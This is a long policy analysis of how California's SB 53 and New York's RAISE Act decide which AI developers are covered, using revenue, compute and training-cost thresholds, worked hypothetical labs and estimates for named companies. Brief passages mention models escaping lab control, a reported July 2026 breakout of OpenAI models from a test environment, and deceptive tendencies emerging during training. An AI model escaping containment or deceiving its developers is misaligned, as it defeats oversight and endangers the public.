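Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law, which fits the committee's account. The most likely explanation for the missing name is that someone suggested $500 million in private talks over the summer, but this is a guess.

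### The case for revenue

Every company already calculates its revenue, and checking the figure requires no knowledge of machine learning. Under the July text, the Attorney General was to prefer definitions that were simple, that a company could apply before it started training, and that outsiders could verify. Revenue is simple and mostly known in advance, but outsiders can verify it only when a company publishes its accounts.

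Revenue is also somewhat related to what a company can afford. If the upper tier's extra duties cost $3 million a year in staff, lawyers and outside evaluators, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, 3% for one with $100 million and 60% for one with $5 million.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the compute test already excludes the companies that most need protecting. A lab with $5 million in revenue and a frontier model has probably spent well over $100 million on training, and $3 million is about 2% of $139 million. The finding that the committee deleted in July made much the same point. Anthropic, in its SB 53 compliance material, defends the exemption as sparing smaller developers "with models at low risk for causing catastrophic harm". But a small developer in SB 53's lower tier has, by definition, trained or begun to train a model that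 the legislature singled out as a possible catastrophic risk.

The better argument for the revenue test is based on future computing prices. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run that costs $139 million today would cost about $17 million in six years. University spin-offs and ordinary software companies could then pass 10^26 operations, and a compute test alone would give them the same duties as the largest developers. The revenue test would keep them in the lower tier without any action by the legislature. It serves the same purpose as the cost test in SB 1047 but doesn't require anyone to work out what a model cost.

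### Rich labs with few sales

A lab with $3 billion from investors and a model as capable as any on the market would fall in SB 53's lower tier if it had no customers. It could easily afford the upper tier's duties, and the lack of customers wouldn't make its model any safer. SB 1047 would have covered the lab in full, because that bill's test was how much the model cost to train.

The lab is still partly covered, so the trade groups' September letter was wrong to describe the bill as applying "only if" a developer had at least $500 million in revenue. But the lab is exempt from the duties that matter most for a company of this kind. A lab that doesn't sell its model is probably using it internally, and it doesn't have to send the state summaries of the risks from that use. It is also exempt from the framework requirement and SB 53's civil penalties.

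Low sales might also mean fewer users, and so fewer chances for some kinds of harm. But low sales don't reduce the risk if the lab gives its model away, if thieves copy the weights, or if the model escapes the lab's control before anyone outside has used it.

Investors expect a return, so most labs of this kind will eventually sell something and cross the $500 million revenue threshold. But a lab could spend several years below it first, and one that plans to release nothing until it has a far stronger model would be in the lower tier when outsiders know least about its work.

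The trade groups wanted the law's coverage to depend on how dangerous the model itself is. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company regulated only if its model proves dangerous has a reason not to look for danger. Researchers also disagree about how to measure properties such as a tendency to deceive, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A law meant to gather evidence about such risks can't easily require that evidence before it applies.

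They also dispute that risk comes only from models. A company might hire a saboteur, let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or combine several modest models into a system more dangerous than any of them. These are failures of an organization, so they argue that the law should pick out organizations, and to that extent they support the general design of SB 53's upper tier. But they would rather measure a company's spending on AI, which is a much better guide than its sales to what goes on inside it.

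### One lab, four measures

A hypothetical lab shows how much the choice matters. It opens in January 2027 and raises $3 billion that year. In 2028 it plans to spend $1.3 billion on R&D. On 1 June 2028 it begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 40,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, for a total of $278 million. It releases the model on 1 February 2029 and earns $300 million that year and $900 million in 2030.

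The table keeps the compute test fixed and varies only the financial test. No version of SB 53 had a test based on capital raised, so the cut-off in the last row is also invented.

| Measure | Cut-off | When the heavier duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (SB 53) | More than $500 million in the preceding year | 1 January 2031 |
| Training cost (SB 1047) | More than $100 million for the model | By late July 2028 |
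| R&D spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | More than $1 billion last year, or planned for this year | 1 June 2028 |
| Capital raised | More than $1 billion in total | 1 June 2028 |

Under SB 53, the lab can release models for 23 months without publishing a framework. Each of the other measures would apply before the first release, but each has faults that show up when the details change.

Training cost depends on prices and bookkeeping. A lab that owns its chips pays no rent for them, so someone has to decide what the chips' time was worth. The working group thought monetary cost was hard to compare between developers for reasons like this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game rules that count only the final training run and ignore discarded branches. A lab that spent $90 million on the version it released and $40 million on versions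 it abandoned would be under SB 1047's threshold if only the released version counted, but over it if the abandoned versions counted too. New York's original bill also relied on training cost.

R&D spending avoids some of these problems because it includes failures as well as successes. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to age well, since the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. Their sample wording also counts planned spending, so a fast-growing lab wouldn't get the extra year that SB 53 allows it. Deciding what to include is difficult, however. Their draft covers work on general-purpose models intended to match or surpass typical human cognition. If $400 million of the invented lab's budget went to a separate system for steering warehouse robots, the lab could claim that it planned to spend only $900 million on covered work. Private companies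 rarely publish budgets in enough detail for outsiders to challenge such a claim.

A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53's affiliate rule already addresses the same problem for revenue.

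Capital raised is the easiest of the three measures to find, because start-ups like to announce it. But if a phone maker owned and funded the hypothetical lab, the lab would have raised nothing, and this measure would miss it. SB 53 would put that lab in the upper tier because it counts the phone maker's revenue. Capital raised also never falls, so a lab that had spent all its money would still appear well funded.

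A law can use more than one of these tests. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the federal government, proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. The spending test would cover the invented lab in 2028. But the proposal has no lower tier, so a lab that trained a frontier model on a budget of $400 million and sold little would have no duties under it. California could cover both labs by adding the spending test to its definition of a large frontier developer and leaving its lower tier as it is. The invented lab would then need a framework from the day its training run began, and the lab with the $400 million budget would keep its basic duties.

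## How New York replaced its training-cost test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, a month before California's SB 53 first included a revenue test. The New York bill applied to companies based on how much they had spent on training. It had a single tier, so a company had either all of the duties or none, regardless of its revenue.

### The thresholds in the June 2025 bill

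The text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). A model could be a frontier model in either of two ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and had a "compute cost" above $100 million;
- its developer made it by distilling a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

A company was a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

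The $100 million total affected only companies that distilled models. Any company that had trained a frontier model from scratch had already passed it, because one such model cost more than $100 million. A company that distilled one model for $9 million had made a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. At that price, the bill would have covered the company only after it had made twelve.

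This makes the distillation rule weaker than its reputation suggests. Lapowsky writes in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the rule was meant to ensure the law covered companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. But a company that only distilled other developers' models would have been a large developer only after spending more than $100 million on the resulting models. The bill's first version, from March 2025, had no $5 million minimum, so it counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, according to the New York State Senate's records.

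The bill valued all computing at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. This was meant to deal with companies that own their chips, which had to use the same prices as companies that rented, even if their own chips were cheap.

Under this method, two identical models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers started training a few months apart. Suppose a run of slightly more than 10^26 operations needs 70 million chip-hours. Its compute cost would be $105 million if it began when chips rented for $1.50 an hour, but $98 million if it began after the price fell to $1.40.

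The definition also counted only the "final training run", which left out abandoned attempts, and the text didn't specify whether that run included reinforcement learning. If a lab spent $95 million on the original run and another $10 million on reinforcement learning, the bill covered it only if both stages counted.

### The December agreement

The Senate vote was 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, but the bill didn't reach Governor Hochul until 9 December. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it.

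Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators understood this as a final offer and wouldn't accept it. For a few days a veto looked likely, City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported.

In the memorandum she issued when she signed the bill, Hochul objected that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the reporting rules, which required developers to report certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of serious harm. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that this could be read to include even a very small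 increase.

It doesn't explain well why New York replaced the cost test, which was awkward in places but quite specific. The parts of the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) announce published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new state office, but don't mention revenue or training cost. The new test most likely came with the rest of California's text. Technology lobbyists had been asking for the two states' rules to match.

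The memorandum also promised that if an unrelated company had modified a model, the original developer could explain the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. The rewritten act has no such clause, but it doesn't prohibit such an explanation.

In the final deal, legislators kept their shorter reporting deadline and won some stricter wording for the frameworks. They gave up the cost test, the distillation rule and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that the cost test would have covered developers with large investments and little or no revenue, as well as foreign companies with lower sales.

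### Three months with two texts

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a chapter amendment follows the signing of the original bill. Hochul signed the original thresholds on 19 December, even though she and legislators had already agreed to drop them, because the legislature wasn't due to meet again until 7 January.

| Date | Event |
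|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the original bill (S6953-B/A6453-B) |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it |
| 6 January 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment (A9449, with S8828 as the Senate version) |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes the amendment |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes it |
| 19 March 2026 | The original text takes effect on paper |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment |
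| 1 January 2027 | The rewritten act takes effect |

BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the votes on the amendment. The original text's 90-day start date fell eight days before Hochul signed the replacement, so a developer that released a model in that week could in theory have broken the original law. Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that he didn't think anyone in the state government was "treating that date as real", and he called the signed version an "interstitial placeholder".

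Anyone writing about the RAISE Act that winter had to choose between the law on the books and the law that everyone expected. Many summaries combined them:

- Alston & Bird described the act as covering "large developers" with revenue above $500 million. That test wasn't yet law, and the description leaves out the lower tier.
- Davis Wright Tremaine listed the old $100 million cost threshold alongside the new penalties and the new office.
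- Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, gave the new penalties but expected enforcement to begin in the spring of 2026, on the old timetable.

An article on Mondaq avoided the problem by giving the old thresholds and warning that the final version hadn't been published.

Some summaries of the amendment misstate what it changed. Cooley's comparison of the old and new versions says that the rewrite removed a yearly independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, but the text that Hochul signed in December contained neither. According to MultiState, lawmakers had removed both in an earlier amendment, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, explained that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Cooley also treats $5 million as a minimum cost for any frontier model, although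 in the signed text that figure applied only to distilled ones. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations among the amendment's additions, but it had been in the bill since the first version.

### Old and new definitions

The revenue test was the most visible change, but the amendment, in the New York State Senate's text, altered almost every part of the definitions:

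| | Signed in December 2025 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, expressly including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Cost of the model | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Test for the company | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Group revenue above $500 million for the upper tier; none for the lower tier |
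| When coverage begins | After the company has trained a model | When it begins training one |
| Company that buys all rights to a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
| Exempt academic research | At any accredited college or university | Only at those in New York, plus Empire AI |

Four invented labs, all operating in New York and making general-purpose models, show how the change works:

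| Lab | Training | Group revenue last year | December text | March text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | One model above 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | $50 million | Full duties | Lower tier |
| Rich newcomer | One model above 10^26 operations, costing $60 million | $8 billion | Not covered | Upper tier |
| Distiller | Twelve models distilled from other companies' frontier models, each far below 10^26 operations and costing $9 million | $900 million | Full duties | Not covered |
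| Incumbent | Three models above 10^26 operations, costing $400 million each | $20 billion | Full duties | Upper tier |

The change removes most of the start-up's obligations. Under the December text, it had to publish a safety protocol before deploying its model, and it couldn't deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Now it has to provide only the basic transparency report and incident reports, until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

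The rich newcomer's low training cost is plausible. If its chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run twice as fast as they would at 16 bits, just over 10^26 operations might take 35 million chip-hours, or about $60 million at $1.70 an hour. The December text would not have covered this company even if it had trained ten such models for $600 million, because none of them would have been a frontier model and only spending on frontier models counted toward the total.

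The distiller leaves the law completely despite its high revenue, because it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The change also affects which of the incumbent's models the law covers. If the incumbent distils one of its $400 million models into a smaller one for $12 million, the December text would have covered both, but the March text covers only the larger one. If it later trains a model like the newcomer's for $60 million, that model is a frontier model under the March text but would not have been one under the December text.

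### Whether the amendment only narrowed the law

Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) described Hochul's proposal as narrowing the bill. After the amendment passed, Morrison Foerster wrote that it "narrows the scope" of the group with the additional obligations. This description fits the start-up and the distiller but not the newcomer, which went from no duties to the heaviest ones.

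The lower tier also extends the law to some developers that had no duties under the December text. A lab with $20 million in revenue that trained a model like the newcomer's for $60 million now has the basic duties, as does a company still in the middle of its first large training run. An out-of-state university could lose its exemption if it trained a frontier model that operated in New York.

The March text also narrowed the law in ways that the four labs don't illustrate. A drug company that spent $200 million training a model only on protein structures could have been a large developer under the December text, but the March text doesn't cover it because its model isn't a foundation model. The old definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation, while the new one requires the company to make the model available to somebody else.

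New York also narrowed the list of events that developers must report. The December list included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment without triggering SB 53's reporting rules. If those models met the old cost threshold and operated in New York, the December wording would very likely have required a report.

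The price of computing determines how far the amendment narrowed the group of covered companies. At $2 per chip-hour, and with the 16-bit chips used in the earlier examples, any run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. Every company that meets the compute test then also meets the cost test, and the amendment mainly lightens the duties of labs with little revenue.

If that price halved every two years, $100 million would buy 1.44 × 10^26 operations after two years and 2.88 × 10^26 after four. The December text would have stopped covering models below those levels, while the March text would still cover everything above 10^26. The amendment therefore narrowed the law most clearly in 2026, and it will look broader relative to the December text as computing gets cheaper. Most of the companies it adds later will be in the lower tier, unless they or their owners have large revenues.

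MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both do cover any lab that has spent $150 million on a frontier model, but only the December version would have required such a lab to publish a safety plan before it had substantial sales.

### Lower penalties

The December text allowed a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul had proposed a $1 million cap for all violations, as in California, so the higher limit for repeat violations was a concession to the legislature.

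The maximum penalty for three violations fell from $70 million to $7 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 14% of revenue to 1.4%. The start-up in the table could have faced a fine of up to $10 million, a fifth of its annual revenue, for one violation, but now the Attorney General cannot fine it under the act.

The March amendment also removed the Attorney General's power, included in the December text, to ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Combined with the ban on unreasonably risky models, this power could have let the state stop a release. The March text provides only for penalties, so the Attorney General would have to seek an injunction under another law.

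Berman and Oberfield called the new amounts "modest". The old amounts would also have been small for a company with tens of billions in revenue, and for such a company the loss of the injunction may matter more than the lower fines.

### What the two sides said

The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. Bores told City & State that it "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, called the result the strongest law in the country. Their joint statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways New York goes further than California, including the faster incident reports, the new office and the higher penalty for repeat violations. It doesn't mention that they had given up the cost test. Gounardes's claim is defensible on the points listed, but New York uses the same tests as California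 to decide which companies belong in which tier.

Industry groups cared most about having the same rules in both states. While the bill awaited Hochul's signature, Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that matching California would in effect create "a national standard". After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". But the group may not have wanted an exact copy. Lapowsky's sources said it had preferred some of the RAISE Act's original language and that Hochul's proposal went further than it had asked.

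Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more hostile. It ran an ad against Bores, who was running for Congress, and attacked his bill as part of a "chaotic patchwork". One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions and that she judged bills on their merits.

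In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) on 12 December, New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the original bill "as passed". Both versions of the act mainly address much larger disasters. The December text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The March text lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 but required the casualties to come from a single incident.

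People who spoke to Lapowsky anonymously made the sharpest criticisms of Hochul's first proposal. One said there was little difference between signing it and a veto, since the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California. Another complained that dropping the distillation rule "let China off the hook". That complaint is overstated, because a Chinese developer that distilled only a few models would probably have been outside the old rule too, and one that trains its own model above 10^26 operations is still covered if the model operates in New York. If that developer belongs to a large group, it is in the upper tier.

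### How closely New York copied California

The definitions that set the two tiers use the same words in both states, except in their cross-references. For example, California's definition of a frontier developer refers to "subdivision (i)", while New York's refers to "subdivision nine of this section". The matching text covers the definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and an affiliate, including the rule for counting later training. Cooley's description of the definitions as "nearly verbatim" is accurate.

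New York also kept provisions from its own bill that affect coverage and that California's law lacks. The law still applies only to models with a connection to the state, and it still exempts academic research, though lawmakers narrowed that exemption to New York institutions. They also moved the definition of a "person" into the new article unchanged. That definition may be the most useful of these provisions for applying the compute test because it refers to groups acting in concert.

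## Which companies fall on each side

Neither law names the companies it covers, and Bot Mutiny points out that New York's announcement of its registration portal didn't name any either. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, still lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among California's early design choices. Outsiders therefore have to classify each company themselves, using public evidence about its training runs and revenue.

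### How to place a company

Revenue is usually the easier test to apply, because most of the companies below are so far above or below $500 million that a rough figure is enough. Revenue in calendar 2025 determines a frontier developer's tier for 2026, and revenue in 2026 determines it for 2027.

Training compute is harder to determine because few developers publish it. The best evidence is a company's own statement that it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or that it is subject to the duties of a large frontier developer. The next best is an outside estimate of the compute used for a particular model. A company's chip count is weaker evidence because it shows only what the company could have trained.

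A placement counts as confirmed if the revenue is clear and the company has made one of those statements. It counts as likely if the revenue is clear and other evidence makes a run above 10^26 more probable than not. All other placements are unknown, although the evidence suggests that some of these companies fall outside both tiers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. If it achieves 40% of that speed, as in the earlier examples, a tenth of each developer's chips would reach 10^26 operations in the time shown here:

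| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Days to reach 10^26 on a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | About 15 |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 17 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Roughly 1.15 million | 25 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 29 or fewer |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 41 to 48 |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres have 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, its main competitor. The estimates for Google and Meta start from all the chips each group owned and assume that its AI lab used about half.

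All five could have passed 10^26 operations in under two months while using most of their chips for other work, but that doesn't show that they did. Anthropic had at least a million H100 equivalents, yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 operations at the earlier estimate of $139 million each. But developers also need chips for experiments and for answering customers' requests, so they can spend heavily without putting much of the money into any single model.

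The best outside estimates of training compute are also getting old. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) after early 2025. This gap matters less because one qualifying model, even one several years old, permanently makes a company a frontier developer.

### Frameworks and registrations

Readers can check these estimates against companies' public documents. *CA SB53* requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so a company that publishes one to comply with it accepts that it belongs in the upper tier.

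OpenAI has done this with its Frontier Governance Framework, the document at issue in the Midas Project's September complaint. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and described it as its way of complying. Neither document states how much compute a particular model took, but a company would have little reason to accept penalties of up to $1 million per violation under a law that didn't apply to it.

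A safety framework helps to classify a company only if the company ties it to the law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published one before California passed SB 53. So had Cohere, a Canadian company whose known models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's public list of upper-tier developers will eventually be a better way to check which companies are in that tier. Registrations aren't due until 1 January 2027, so a company missing from the list in December 2026 may not have filed yet.

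Journalists have named some of the companies they expect the RAISE Act to cover. Chip Dispatch, summarizing a TechCrunch report of 10 November, wrote that developers "including OpenAI and Anthropic" would have to register. Global Relay, a compliance publication, names the same two and adds that both expressed support for the Act. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* adds Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI "and a few others". These are predictions about who is covered, not records of who has filed, and calling a company a "frontier" lab because its models are good ignores the compute test.

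Finding lower-tier companies this way is much harder. They don't have to register in New York or publish frameworks, and their incident reports are confidential, so the basic transparency report is the only document outsiders could look for.

It could be hard to tell from a published report whether a lab is in the lower tier, because many developers already put the seven required items in the model card that accompanies a release. A lower-tier lab could comply without mentioning SB 53, and a lab outside both tiers could publish the same items out of habit. A report would show which it was only if the lab wrote that it was publishing the report as a frontier developer. We can't confirm that any lab with revenue below $500 million has done so.

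### The big American companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all far above the $500 million revenue threshold. In calendar 2025, Amazon had revenue of more than $700 billion, Google's parent Alphabet more than $400 billion, Microsoft about $305 billion and Meta about $200 billion. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure is the sum of the four quarters in the calendar year. At those rates, even Meta takes in $500 million in less than a day, so all four had passed the revenue threshold for 2027 by the first days of January 2026.

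These companies therefore cannot fall in the lower tier. Compute alone determines whether each is a large frontier developer or not a frontier developer at all.

**Google** is likely in the upper tier. It hasn't published the training compute of its Gemini models, so the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI counts Google's AI lab among the five developers that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025, though it isn't clear whether the lab had more than OpenAI. Google has also trained several generations of models to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It would be surprising if none of its training runs had passed 10^26, but Anthropic's disclosure has made this kind of inference less safe than it looked in November.

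**Meta** probably qualifies too, but this is less certain. The largest model for which it has given usable figures is Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training in April 2025. Meta said the model used 288 billion parameters for each token and the Llama 4 training data exceeded 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the threshold. According to Epoch AI, Meta reorganized its AI work later that year and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Given that promise and its more than a million chips, Meta has probably started at least one run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, and starting one is enough to qualify. But it may not have if it has been as sparing with compute as Anthropic.

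For **xAI**, there is better evidence about a particular model. It trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their full speed, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days, and the training took longer than that. Epoch AI estimates in its database of models that the later Grok 4 used around 5 × 10^26 operations. Even if the true figure were half that, Grok 4 would be well above the 10^26 threshold. The only reason this placement isn't confirmed is that xAI hasn't published a total.

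The group's revenue is also clearly above the $500 million threshold, however a court reads the SpaceX merger. xAI earned $3.2 billion in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its second data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That rent counts as revenue even though it is unrelated to xAI's own models, and at the full rate it would pass $500 million in less than two weeks. The computing power counts toward Anthropic's models, however, because Anthropic uses it.

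**Microsoft**'s status is unknown. Much of its AI business is running OpenAI's models for customers, which isn't training, but it also trains its own models. Microsoft said it used about 15,000 H100s to train MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025. On the same assumptions as before, those chips would need 193 days to reach 10^26 operations, so that model was probably below the threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, said afterwards that until October 2025 the company's contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train. That limit is gone, so the earlier models are weak evidence of what Microsoft trained in 2026.

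**Amazon**'s status is unknown for similar reasons. It makes the Nova models but hasn't given the figures needed to calculate their training compute. Its largest AI data centre, in Indiana, contained about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but those chips mostly served Anthropic. Epoch AI's author says they know little about the scale of Microsoft's or Amazon's own frontier work.

**Nvidia** belongs in the same group. Epoch AI lists it with Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's ByteDance as one of seven developers known to have enough hardware for very large training runs. Nvidia publishes unusually full details of its models. Nemotron-4, from 2024, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Because Nvidia's revenue is well over $100 billion, it would enter the upper tier as soon as it began a run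 five or six times as large.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is private, and Anthropic was private until November 2026, so reports of their revenue usually give annualized run rates. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of investor Nathan Benaich's annual AI industry survey, puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's share at $9 billion, which leaves roughly $21 billion for OpenAI.

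The statutes count revenue actually earned, but dividing these run rates by twelve gives monthly revenue of about $750 million for Anthropic and $1.75 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Each company therefore seems to have earned more than the annual threshold in December alone.

The figures for 2026 are higher. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion at the end of March, and the two companies' combined run rate had reached $105 billion by late summer. Outsiders can also check Anthropic's revenue in the audited accounts it had to publish before its shares began trading in November.

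The remaining test is whether OpenAI meets the compute threshold. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model at its release in February 2025, and has since had enough chips for many training runs of that size. It hasn't published total training compute for any of its recent models. But it has accepted SB 53's duties, which is better evidence than any estimate and confirms that it belongs in the upper tier.

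Anthropic is harder to classify. In its statement of 4 December, it put most of its 2026 models below the threshold of 10^26 operations and didn't identify any above it. If every Claude model were below that threshold, and Anthropic had never begun a training run intended to pass it, the company would be outside both tiers, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities.

That is possible but hard to believe. Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 and has never suggested that the law doesn't apply to it. The statement about "most" of the models released this year also leaves out unreleased ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's newly published charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored significantly higher than Fable 5.2, the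 company's strongest released model. Internal models count toward the compute test just as released ones do.

The Chinese article also describes the figure as the compute used in a single training run, whereas both laws count the compute for the original run plus everything the developer does to the model afterwards. If Anthropic counted only the latest round of training for each version, some of the models it put below 10^26 could be above it under the statutes. But the article may just be loosely worded, and the clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning suggests that Anthropic counted all of a model's training.

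Anthropic's next large training run should remove any remaining doubt about whether it is a frontier developer. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov expects the run, which Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. This is an outsider's guess, but even if it is ten times too high, Anthropic would qualify on the first day of training, if it hadn't already.

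Anthropic is therefore also confirmed, based on its own conduct. If it withdrew its framework and announced that none of its models had ever passed the compute threshold, nobody outside the company could disprove that using public evidence.

### Well-funded labs with little revenue

The lower tier covers developers that have trained a frontier model and earn no more than $500 million. The obvious candidates are well-funded new labs with famous founders. They easily meet the revenue condition, but it is much less clear whether any of them has begun a large enough training run.

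**Safe Superintelligence**, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the clearest example. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, and had nothing to sell. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $139 million, less than 5% of that money. The lab has been secretive about its research, so it is unclear whether it has started one. If it has, it is in the lower tier, but if it is still working on new methods at a smaller scale, neither law covers it.

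**Thinking Machines Lab**, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models that other companies have trained. On the narrower reading of the compute test, the compute used to train the original model doesn't count toward the total for Thinking Machines or its customers. Fine-tuning itself usually takes far less compute than the original training. Tinker therefore doesn't make the lab a frontier developer, though training a large model of its own could.

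**Reflection AI** has given the clearest sign of wanting to train at this scale. When it raised $2 billion in October 2025, it announced plans for an open-weight frontier model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The number of tokens decides nothing without the number of parameters, however. At 30 trillion tokens, a model would have to use about 556 billion parameters for every token to reach 10^26 operations in its original run:

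10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^11

That is far more than the published open-weight models of this kind use. Reflection said it was building mixture-of-experts models, which are designed to keep that number low. Its model could therefore compete with the best open ones and still be well under the compute threshold.

**Mistral**, the leading French developer, was probably outside both tiers at the end of 2025. It said it trained its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would need 964 days to perform 10^26 operations, roughly as long as Mistral had existed, so the model was clearly below the threshold.

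Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion that year. If he was right, and Mistral first passes the compute threshold with a training run in 2027, the company would go directly into the upper tier.

**Cohere** also appears to be outside both tiers. Its Command A model, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly four times as many as the large model in the earlier worked example used. Cohere's annualized revenue was about $240 million at the end of 2025, so it would enter the lower tier in 2026 if it began a large enough training run that year.

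As far as we can establish, none of these five labs has publicly identified itself as a frontier developer. The known models from Mistral and Cohere suggest that neither company is covered. For the other three, there isn't enough evidence to choose between the lower tier and no coverage. Their silence shouldn't count as evidence that they have stayed below the compute threshold, because the laws don't require a transparency report from a lab that hasn't released its model.

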